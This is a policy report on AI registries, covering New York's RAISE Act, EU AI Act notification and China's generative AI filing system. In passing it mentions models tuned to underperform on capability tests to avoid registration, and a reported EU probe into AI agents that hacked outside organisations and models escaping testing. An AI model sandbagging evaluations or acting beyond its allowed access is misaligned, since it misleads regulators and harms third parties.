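# Registration of highly capable AI and the problem of unregistered developers

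## What an AI registry records and who stays off it

An AI registry is an official list in which certain AI models or their developers must be recorded, along with prescribed information about each. Governments have long kept such lists of companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices, but AI registries are recent. China announced a registry of algorithms in 2021 and later widened it, the EU's AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission about their largest models, and New York will start listing large AI developers on 1 January 2027. A registry's usefulness depends partly on who is missing from it.

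The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, firm or product be known to a government agency in order to participate legally in a jurisdiction. She borrows the term "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that early states needed maps of plots and fixed surnames before they could tax people reliably. In her account, advanced AI is still largely illegible to governments. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but they can't do the same with a model kept on a company's own servers, so governments know little beyond what companies choose to disclose.

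### Registering, notifying and asking permission

If a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue is about to train a very large model, its obligations depend on which legal instrument applies.

Under a registration rule, a developer files a form and continues its work. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe this as a "check-the-box activity" that lets government monitor a field and respond when something goes wrong. New York's rule is close to pure registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer will give the state its trading names, its addresses, three contacts and, if it is privately held, a list of everyone who owns 5% or more. It will renew the filing every two years and pay a share of the running costs. Nobody examines the model, and the section gives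 officials no procedure for rejecting a filing. Operating without a current filing is still unlawful, with a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Notification is a duty to report an event by a deadline. In the EU, the event is a model crossing a size threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the company two weeks to report after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will do so. The company may argue in the notification that its model, though large, does not pose "systemic risks". The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model as risky even if nobody reported it. It must also publish a list of the models it classes as risky, so the notifications contribute to something very like a registry.

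Unlike registration, a licence authorises an activity that is "otherwise legally prohibited", as Guha and colleagues define it. The company applies and must wait until an agency has reviewed the evidence and agreed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models, and considers requiring a licence to train a model, to release its weights (the numbers it has learned), or to give customers remote access. A framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), would make the licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting.

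These categories overlap, and some schemes called registration work as licences in practice. The practical test is whether an official can refuse or withdraw permission. Under Hadfield's proposal, a developer would not have to meet a standard or pass a test to register. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, and the government could suspend the registration, which she likens to an "off-switch". That power makes the scheme partly a licence. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, still argues for keeping registration and licensing separate for now, because safety evaluations are too immature to support a decision to refuse.

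### Companies, models, training runs and hardware

Legislators also choose what the registry lists. Listing companies is the cheapest option. It gives officials each company's name, owners and a contact person, but doesn't show how many models the company has trained.

McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that would record each model's size, the computation and data used to train it, an outline of its architecture, its security measures and the results of any evaluations. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. They would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, so a model that a company trains and uses only in-house would not appear.

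Registering training runs lets officials learn of a model before it is finished. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report ongoing or planned development of models above a set size. The order also covered the possession of large computing clusters. The Trump administration repealed it in January 2025.

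Registries can also cover data centres and chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a registry of data centres drawing more than about one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and a separate registry of chips in which every sale updates the owner and location. It rates both as highly feasible in under a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add serial numbers and declared end uses, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would track each chip from fabrication to destruction and have cloud companies report large computing jobs. Officials could use these records to see where someone might train a large model, but not what anyone had trained there. Chip sellers and data-centre operators file the information, so it need not come from the developer. If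 a large cluster has no declared training run, a regulator has reason to ask questions.

### Why the laws count computation

Any of these lists needs a rule for who belongs on it. For advanced AI, that rule has mostly been based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110 measured computing clusters by their speed, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About ten thousand such chips would have to run at that speed for a year to reach 10^26 operations, the line above which New York and California call a model a "frontier model".

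Legislators care about what a model can do, but they use training compute as a proxy because of scaling laws. These describe the observed pattern that models trained with more computation make smaller prediction errors, which tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler also describe compute's administrative advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the firm renting out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets, and because it tracks cost, a high threshold spares small firms. Tests of capability are a better guide to danger, but they come later and, as Guha and colleagues point out, researchers have no agreed way to turn "catastrophic risk" into a standard a regulator can apply. A developer who wanted to stay off the registry could also tune a model to do badly on the tests.

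The case against using a compute threshold is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 10^25 two years later. At the high end, it would need less than 3 × 10^22, which is below both the 10^23 that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as the usual mark of a general-purpose model and the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The leading companies stay above a fixed threshold because they use more compute each year, but followers that reproduce an older capability with less compute fall below it.

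A model can also perform better than its training computation would suggest if it works longer on each question, or samples many answers and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model does more computation at the time of use, and finds that every existing threshold regime ignores this. Training after the main run raises a related problem. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out of the count, partly because fine-tuning typically added only around 1% to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have both become more important since then, and treats the old measure as a good example of a proxy failing. New York counts later training towards its threshold, which now looks like the better choice.

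The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only an "initial filter" for deciding whom to examine more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity goes ahead. This defence works well when the filter catches a harmless model, since the only result is unnecessary paperwork, but less well when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the registry exists to find such models. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold partly addresses this problem, but the Commission must first learn that the model exists.

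### The uses of a list

The most basic use of an AI registry is knowing which developers exist. A second is having someone to contact when there is an incident. Company law solved the same problem by requiring each corporation to name an agent who can receive legal papers, so that a claimant does not have to find the shareholders.

A registry also lets the state attach further duties to registration. Guha and colleagues note, for example, that unless each model has a fixed identity, a regulator cannot tell whether ten incident reports concern one system or ten. American medical-device law adds light controls to registration for simple devices, and inspections or prior approval for riskier ones. There is some evidence that registration itself changes conduct, since hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But the further duties still have to be enforced. In a sample of clinical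 trials subject to federal reporting rules, almost 55% were in violation, and the responsible agencies avoided punishing anyone.

The most ambitious claim for registration is that it exposes developers who are not on the list. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, concede that most if not all of those who register will mean no harm. They count this as a benefit because those who do not register then merit a closer look from law enforcement. Their argument also requires, though they do not say so, some other record, such as a chip sale or a published model, to show that an unregistered developer is active. Developers may also be missing from the registry for several reasons, not all of them suspicious.

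### Four ways to be missing

A holdout is an actor that does what a registry is meant to record but does not appear in it. Some holdouts do not know they have to register. That is hard to imagine for a company training a model from scratch with 10^26 operations, but less so for one modifying somebody else's model. In the EU, such a company takes on a provider's obligations once its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and the original developer may never have published that total. Ignorance does not generally cancel the duty, so the unaware developer is breaking the law, though often without the intent that serious penalties require. Under America's foreign-agent registration law, only wilful violations can lead to prison.

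Evaders know about the duty to register but conceal what they are doing, for example by understating the size of a training run. They too are breaking the law. A developer who stops training just short of a threshold is legally designing around the rule. Nvidia did the same when the United States banned exports of its fastest AI chips to China and it made slower ones that fell under the limit.

Other developers are out of legal reach. New York's statute covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a laboratory abroad with no New York business has no obligations under it. EU law applies more broadly. A foreign company that offers a model on the EU market, even as a download, has obligations there, but if it ignores them and has no staff or assets in Europe, it may never be penalized.

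The last group falls outside the definition, so it breaks no law by not registering. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires registration only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. It exempts academic research at New York's universities and leaves out public bodies, because it defines a "person" as nongovernmental. The registry doesn't need to cover most of those left out. A small firm counts as a holdout only when its model is as capable as the registered ones.

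### Two measures of coverage

Coverage by count is the number of registered actors divided by the number that should be registered. Risk-weighted coverage is the share of total risk that comes from registered actors. If nine of ten developers register and the tenth carries half the risk, coverage by count is 90% but risk-weighted coverage is 50%. If the nine share the other half equally, each carries under 6% of the total, and the unregistered developer is nine times as dangerous as any of them.

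The denominator of the first fraction is usually less reliable than the numerator. Officials can count filings, but they have to estimate how many developers never filed, and two more undiscovered ones would bring 90% down to 75%. The denominator also depends on what "should" means. If the tenth developer trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it doesn't have to file in New York, and the state can truthfully report that every developer required to register has done so, even though half the risk is outside the registry. Shares of risk are even harder to establish because nobody observes them directly. Using training compute as a stand-in would give the least weight to developers that have learned to get more capability from less compute.

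## Who must register under AI laws and bills

To count unregistered developers, one must first decide who has to register. China's registry centers on online services that can sway public opinion. American and European lawmakers start from the size of the model or its developer, but they disagree about which size matters, what developers must report, when they must report it and who may read the reports. A company can be required to notify the EU about a training run without having to file anything in New York.

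### Two designs for a model registry

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield and colleagues called for national registries of large generative models. They wanted governments to set the threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, which in the United States might sit in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The model and the data files would stay with the developer. The office would keep the descriptions confidential, unlike the public database that the EU was then considering.

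A developer who filed inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, with removal from the registry as the minimum. The proposal also makes it unlawful for developers and customers to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a company removed for a careless filing would lose its lawful market. This is a severe sanction for a scheme that its proponents present as simple paperwork, and they suggest no milder penalty for an honest mistake.

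In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed numerical thresholds for registration. A model would have to be registered if it met any one of four tests: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a short piece of text), at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs, or, for models in dangerous fields, at least 10^23 operations of training compute. They chose the values to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. The data threshold was about six times the largest training set they could find, the 1.6 × 10^13 tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.1.

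The tests cover different models. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10^12 active parameters trained on 10^13 tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is too few to meet the compute test, but the model must register because of its size. A model a tenth as large, trained on ten times the data, uses the same compute and must register because of its data.

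The limit for dangerous fields is a thousand times lower than the general one. It applies to models trained mainly on data about nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, cyberattacks or self-replication, and to models that have demonstrably made such work easier for newcomers. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register before releasing a model to the public, but evidence that an ordinary model helps beginners break into computers may well emerge after release. The scheme would need a separate deadline for models whose dangerous skills are discovered after release.

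McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration before a model's release. American regulators require it before clinical trials of a drug begin and before a pesticide is manufactured, and McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if testers lose control of it or thieves copy its weights. They settled on release because monitoring development would require a much larger government apparatus, and because early filings would contain many guesses.

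A registry of models also has to define what counts as one model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3. Under the proposal, developers could register a family through its most capable members and file a full new entry only when a version exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, compute or data. Smaller updates would need only a name. If the comparison is always with the latest version, a developer could double training compute through four successive increases of 19% without having to file a full entry.

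The law would rely mainly on requiring customers to check that a model is registered, and secondarily on fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. The registrant would have to be a recognisable legal entity, so an informal group of volunteers training a model together over the internet would have to incorporate before it could comply.

### Washington's lapsed duty and the bills in Congress

The United States had a federal reporting requirement for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to McKernon and colleagues, developers would report their training runs and how they protected them physically and digitally, who owned the model weights and how the owners secured them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack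 a model to find its weaknesses. No existing model met the general threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter on what they had done in the past three months and what they expected to do in the next six. A company planning in March to start a large training run in August would have had to disclose it months before training began. None of the other schemes requires plans that far ahead on a fixed schedule. McKernon and colleagues preferred two updates a year because they thought quarterly filing would put laboratories under constant administrative pressure for little extra safety information. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025.

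The main proposals now in Congress go well beyond registration. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in early December 2026, describes three of them, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill, since it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

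A regulator that approves releases or sends evaluators into companies will end up with a list of those companies, even if Congress doesn't call it a registry. The list would probably contain better information than a registry alone, since officials would see the models. Like a registry, though, it would miss developers who never apply for approval. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might still have to file separately with New York.

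### New York's list of developers

Only large frontier developers must register under section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill that rewrote the Act, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that passed the $500 million revenue test in the previous calendar year.

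Large frontier developers must register early. Section 1428 forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current statement and a paid-up share of the costs. The definition also counts the compute a developer intends to use, so a company that has begun a run of 3 × 10^26 operations can't wait for the total to pass 10^26 before filing. But because the rule covers only activity in New York, a company that trains in Texas and has no connection with New York need not file until it offers the model in New York.

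Companies file the statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Privately held companies must name everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the past five years. Publicly traded companies must name only holders of 50% or more, so a listed company without one names nobody. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the details change materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Under the New York State Senate's text of the law, the list will omit contact details, but the text doesn't specify whether it will include ownership details.

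The statement contains nothing about the models, so the published list doesn't show what a company has trained, with how much compute or where. Other parts of the Act require some disclosure about models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. Every three months, unless they agree another schedule, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models in-house. They have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the registry could later record models without another vote in the legislature.

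The office can impose the daily penalty for not filing only after notice and a hearing. The penalty comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and the company would still owe its share of the office's costs. A larger penalty may also apply. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads this as covering the disclosure statement. The wording supports that reading, though no court has tested it. The daily penalty applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act defines only the terms "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", not "large frontier model". A judge would probably see what the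 legislature meant, but a company could still cite the missing definition to contest its fine.

The revenue test creates the most important gap. It counts only the previous year's revenue, not investment, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model well above 10^26 operations in 2027 and stay off the list until 2028 because its 2026 revenue was only $400 million. It would stay off longer if its 2027 revenue were also $500 million or less. Some rules would still apply to the company. Frontier developers of any size must publish a basic report when they release a frontier model, must report serious incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the public report is due only at release, so the state may not know before then that the company is training a model.

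The Act excludes public bodies, so the state will list private developers but not a federal laboratory, a state agency or a foreign ministry, whatever models they train. The Act also names Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York's research institutions shared computing power, as exempt. A 2019 mayoral order in New York City set up a registry of algorithmic tools used by the city's own agencies. McKernon and colleagues call it the first significant model registry, but it leaves out private developers. If a public body trained a frontier model for research and no city agency used it to make decisions, the body would appear on neither list.

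California regulates the same companies as New York but does not register them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the same compute and revenue thresholds, and New York copied much of its language on risk frameworks and reports. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York allows 72 hours. SB 53 does not require a disclosure statement or ownership filing, or create an official list of large developers. Anyone who wants a list has to assemble it from company websites and whatever reports the state has received. This takes about an afternoon for the best-known laboratories, and New York's list will add little about them beyond their owners and a telephone number. The list will be more useful for learning about little-known companies, provided they file.

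### Notification in the EU

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's figure, and applies no revenue test. A developer with ten employees and no sales has to notify the Commission if it trains a model above that threshold for the European market, even if it publishes the model's weights. The AI Act relieves open-source developers of some paperwork, but the European Commission confirms that this relief does not extend to models with systemic risk.

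The two-week period starts when the developer knows that its model will reach the threshold, which can be before training begins. A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations arguably knows this on the day it commits to the plan. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the duty arises when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. Companies submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform that they also use for incident reports and safety frameworks, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models above the threshold may lawfully be unregistered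 for now.

The Commission can designate a model even if its developer doesn't notify it. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts, who first met around the time enforcement began. After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. New York's office has no equivalent power to list a company that doesn't come forward. It is less clear how readily the Commission will use its power. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had given further rules on the designation criteria a lower priority for the year. The criteria already annexed to the Act still apply. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass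 10^25 operations. The Commission may therefore be busy with the models that developers do notify.

The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a list that is easy to confuse with it, a first list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. Signing that code does not show whether an organisation has trained a large model. The announcement contains no list of models.

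Officials do appear to have their own working list. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026. The office asked extra questions of those whose models carry systemic risk, so it must already have sorted the recipients into two groups. Mätzler was close to the process because his firm represents AI developers before the EU.

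The Commission has been able to make those requests since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks or to restrict or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million, about forty times the total of New York's daily penalty over a year. The Commission says it will try informal talks with developers first and use these powers only if talks fail.

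The EU's coverage is least certain for models that stay inside the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission interprets the market broadly, to include models that a company uses in-house for a process essential to a service it sells, or in a way that affects people's rights. That leaves room for dispute over a model used only to speed up its developer's own research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid notifying regulators of a dangerous model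 by not selling it.

### Systems whose developers judge them exempt

The EU has a second registry, for uses of AI instead of models of a certain size. Companies must register "high-risk" systems that fall in listed areas. Systems for education, for example, go into a public database. Entries for policing and migration go into a section closed to the public, and companies register critical-infrastructure systems at national level. A company may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area, perhaps because it only sorts job applications into folders. Lawmakers had to decide whether a company that exempted itself this way should still register.

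In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty, but Parliament and the member states kept it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and shortens the form. Companies no longer have to summarize why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they offer it. They must still state which legal ground for exemption they rely on. They must also document their full assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities on request.

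Self-exemption is a problem for any registry, including one for frontier models. If companies that judge themselves outside the rules need not file, an official who finds no entry for a company can't tell whether it decided it was exempt, never considered the question, or is hiding. The EU's solution makes a company that decided it was exempt leave a record that officials can check. New York requires nothing similar from a developer who concludes that its training run came to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the state's threshold. The EU's own notification rule has the same gap just below 10^25, since a developer need not report a model that it calculates to be under the line. Lawmakers could apply the same solution here with little added burden by requiring a one-page declaration from any developer that comes within, say, a factor of three of a threshold.

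The shorter form will make weak claims harder for journalists and researchers to spot, because the public part of the database will show that a company has claimed an exemption but not its reasoning. They will also have to wait, since the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

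### Hardware registers under a treaty

Proposals for international agreements would register chips and data centres rather than companies or models. Registration would follow a physical event such as a sale, regardless of anyone's revenue or intentions. One such plan, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would register data centres as small as one megawatt, a low threshold that would cover much more than the EU's or New York's rules. A data centre of that size holds about 1,000 chips. If each chip sustains 40% of its rated 10^15 operations a second, the facility performs 4 × 10^17 operations a second. It would need about nine and a half months to reach the EU's threshold and almost eight years to reach New York's.

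Most of the sites on such a register would therefore never host a notifiable run on their own. Their owners would still have to register, because a developer can spread one run over several sites, and a register limited to sites at least as large as a frontier data centre would miss all of those sites. The list would be long and include many harmless entries. A state that refused to join the agreement would also keep every developer on its territory out of it, whatever those developers preferred.

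### Companies or models

These differences stem from a disagreement about what AI law should regulate. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI and identifying them by a feature of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development. They consider a model's training compute a poor trigger. Much of the danger they have in mind comes from how a company behaves across all its work: how well it guards its weights and research secrets, what it does with unreleased models, and whether it keeps its safety promises under commercial pressure. Financial supervisors already take a similar approach, examining the bank as a whole as well as each loan.

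Registering companies rather than models has practical advantages. Companies are few, have addresses and last longer than models. A registry of companies needs no rule about when a fine-tuned version becomes a new model, and it still works when developers move computation from training to later stages. It also covers models kept in-house better. Suppose a company earning $40 billion a year trains a model above 10^26 operations in New York and uses it only for AI research. McKernon and colleagues' registry would not include the model, since the company never releases it, and in Europe the company could argue that the model isn't on the market. The company would still have to file in New York.

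The main objection to revenue and spending thresholds is that they can miss small developers with highly capable models. A small developer may stay below the threshold if it reproduces a frontier model cheaply or builds on weights that someone else has published. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach misses some of these developers in exchange for sparing small firms. It rests on the reasonable assumption that the largest companies will usually reach new and dangerous capabilities first, but that assumption is less useful for locating a danger a year or two later, when others have caught up. The gap is acceptable in a registry meant to give early warning, but not in one meant to find everyone who has a given capability.

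Corporate structure also affects who must register. New York adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, so a large company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its training into a small subsidiary. But the Act counts a firm as an affiliate only if there is control, and a large investor can pay for most of a laboratory's work without controlling it. A threshold based on the laboratory's spending would cover that arrangement, whoever provided the money. It would also cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which New York leaves out. Revenue is easier to audit, but it is a worse measure for this purpose because a frontier developer's largest expenses often come before its sales.

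A list of companies is also of limited help once something has gone wrong. An official investigating a cyberattack needs to know which model was involved, whether its weights are public and who else is running it. McKernon and colleagues want registries to record open-weight status because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If the developer closes, its entry on a list of companies lapses, but those copies stay in use.

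New York requires a developer to register only if it meets both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This keeps the list short but exempts any developer that misses either one. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations does not have to file, and neither does a company with $40 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25. Both would have to notify the European Commission if they planned to sell the model in Europe. If meeting either threshold were enough, New York would cover both companies, but also every retailer and bank that earns $500 million a year and has never trained a model. Replacing revenue with spending on AI development would exclude the retailers and banks and make an either-or rule workable.

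## China's registry of generative AI services

China's registry covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's size or the developer's revenue. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counts 1,245 such services as of 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications that run on them. China has a much longer record than New York or the EU of how companies respond to mandatory AI registration.

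### Filing and local registration

The registry grew out of an older one for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. McKernon and colleagues explain that rules announced in 2021 required a provider whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilize people to report its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Later rules extended this requirement to software that synthesizes voices, images and text. In 2023 the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services extended it to large language models.

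The 2023 measures also require a security assessment, but only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The draft would have required one from every provider before it offered generative AI to the public. The narrower wording may matter little in practice, since almost any public chatbot can produce political text. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, 朱 and 吕 (2026) tell companies to ask first whether they serve the public in mainland China.

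A company that offers its own model to the public must complete the full procedure, which Chinese officials call filing. The company assesses the service, writes a report and applies through its local cyberspace office. The national administration handles the final stage, and in 2026 it has published new totals every two months. In its filing, the company usually explains where the model came from, what data it was trained on, what it can do and how the company controls its output. New York requires none of this in its disclosure statement. A company that runs another developer's open-source model on its own servers must also file if nobody has filed that model yet.

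Companies that only connect an app to a filed model through an API follow a lighter procedure called registration. The local office records who runs the app, which model it uses, what it offers and how the company will meet its own safety duties. Companies often assume that the model's filing covers them. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a filed model's question-answering to its own product and did nothing further. Local inspectors decided that the product was itself a public AI service and told the company to complete the missing procedure.

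Companies can usually write prompts for a filed model, connect it to a library of documents or change its output format without affecting the filing. Substantial retraining can produce a new service that needs its own filing, but the published rules don't specify how much retraining that takes. 朱 and 吕 would consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do materially different things, and who controls it and is responsible for its output. The EU uses a numerical threshold, a third of the original training compute. Without a threshold in China, two companies could do the same fine-tuning and disagree in good faith about whether it requires a new filing.

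Once an application is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Anyone can then check the number against the published lists. The operator of an unregistered application can only omit the number or give a false one.

### How much of this is approval

China's full filing procedure for generative AI services is closer to a licence than a filing, because officials can keep a service off the market by withholding a filing number. The Chinese word for filing, *beian*, suggests only depositing papers for the record. *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*, by the journalist Feng, describes the rules as requiring the authorities to screen and register services before the public can use them. Officials have also ordered an operator to shut off a service because it skipped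 the assessment.

Local registration is closer to ordinary registration, because the national administration has already reviewed the underlying model. The published lists therefore mix entries showing that a service passed a review with entries that mainly show who is using a reviewed model. They include only completed procedures, so a reader cannot tell a company still awaiting a decision from one that never applied.

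### Growth since 2025

By the end of March 2025, the national list had 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that the authorities added 446 filings and 330 registrations during 2025. The pace slowed in January and February 2026, with 48 filings and 46 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

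The pace then picked up, with 120 filings and 68 registrations in May and June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Filings stayed close to that level, but registrations rose to 133 in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and to 224 in September and October.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally | Source |
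|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – | Xinhua |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 朱 and 吕 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The filings since July include ten services that run on the phone itself. Foreign companies that want Chinese customers also file. In November, Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to iPads and laptops, which Yicai also reported in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

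### Finding services that had not filed

Among the early targets were resellers of foreign chatbots. Feng reports that in the first half of 2024 the national regulator and its local offices punished several website operators for selling access to services such as ChatGPT. The Chongqing office named a small studio that ran more than ten websites and had offered ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment". It summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access at once. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the regulator had no local OpenAI service to act against, but it could act against the reseller. Some Chinese developers and companies instead reached unregistered services directly through virtual private networks, which route traffic through another country, so there was no local seller to punish.

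A broader national campaign began in April 2025. By 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. The campaign covered unregistered services as well as face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels on AI-generated content. Xinhua gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the products were unregistered services.

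Shanghai's results suggest that unregistered services may have been a small part of the total. The city's regulator ordered platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD to remove unauthorized AI products, and treated lack of registration as one of six types of violation. TechNode reported that the city had taken down about 2,700 AI agents but had penalized only three services over registration. Some of the agents may also have lacked registration, so three is a minimum. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the city told app stores to remove 54 apps and penalized three sites that had refused to change their practices.

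The next campaign began on 30 April 2026 and gave registration more emphasis. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists failure to complete large-model filing among the targets of the first phase. By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). This total, too, combines registration failures with weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels.

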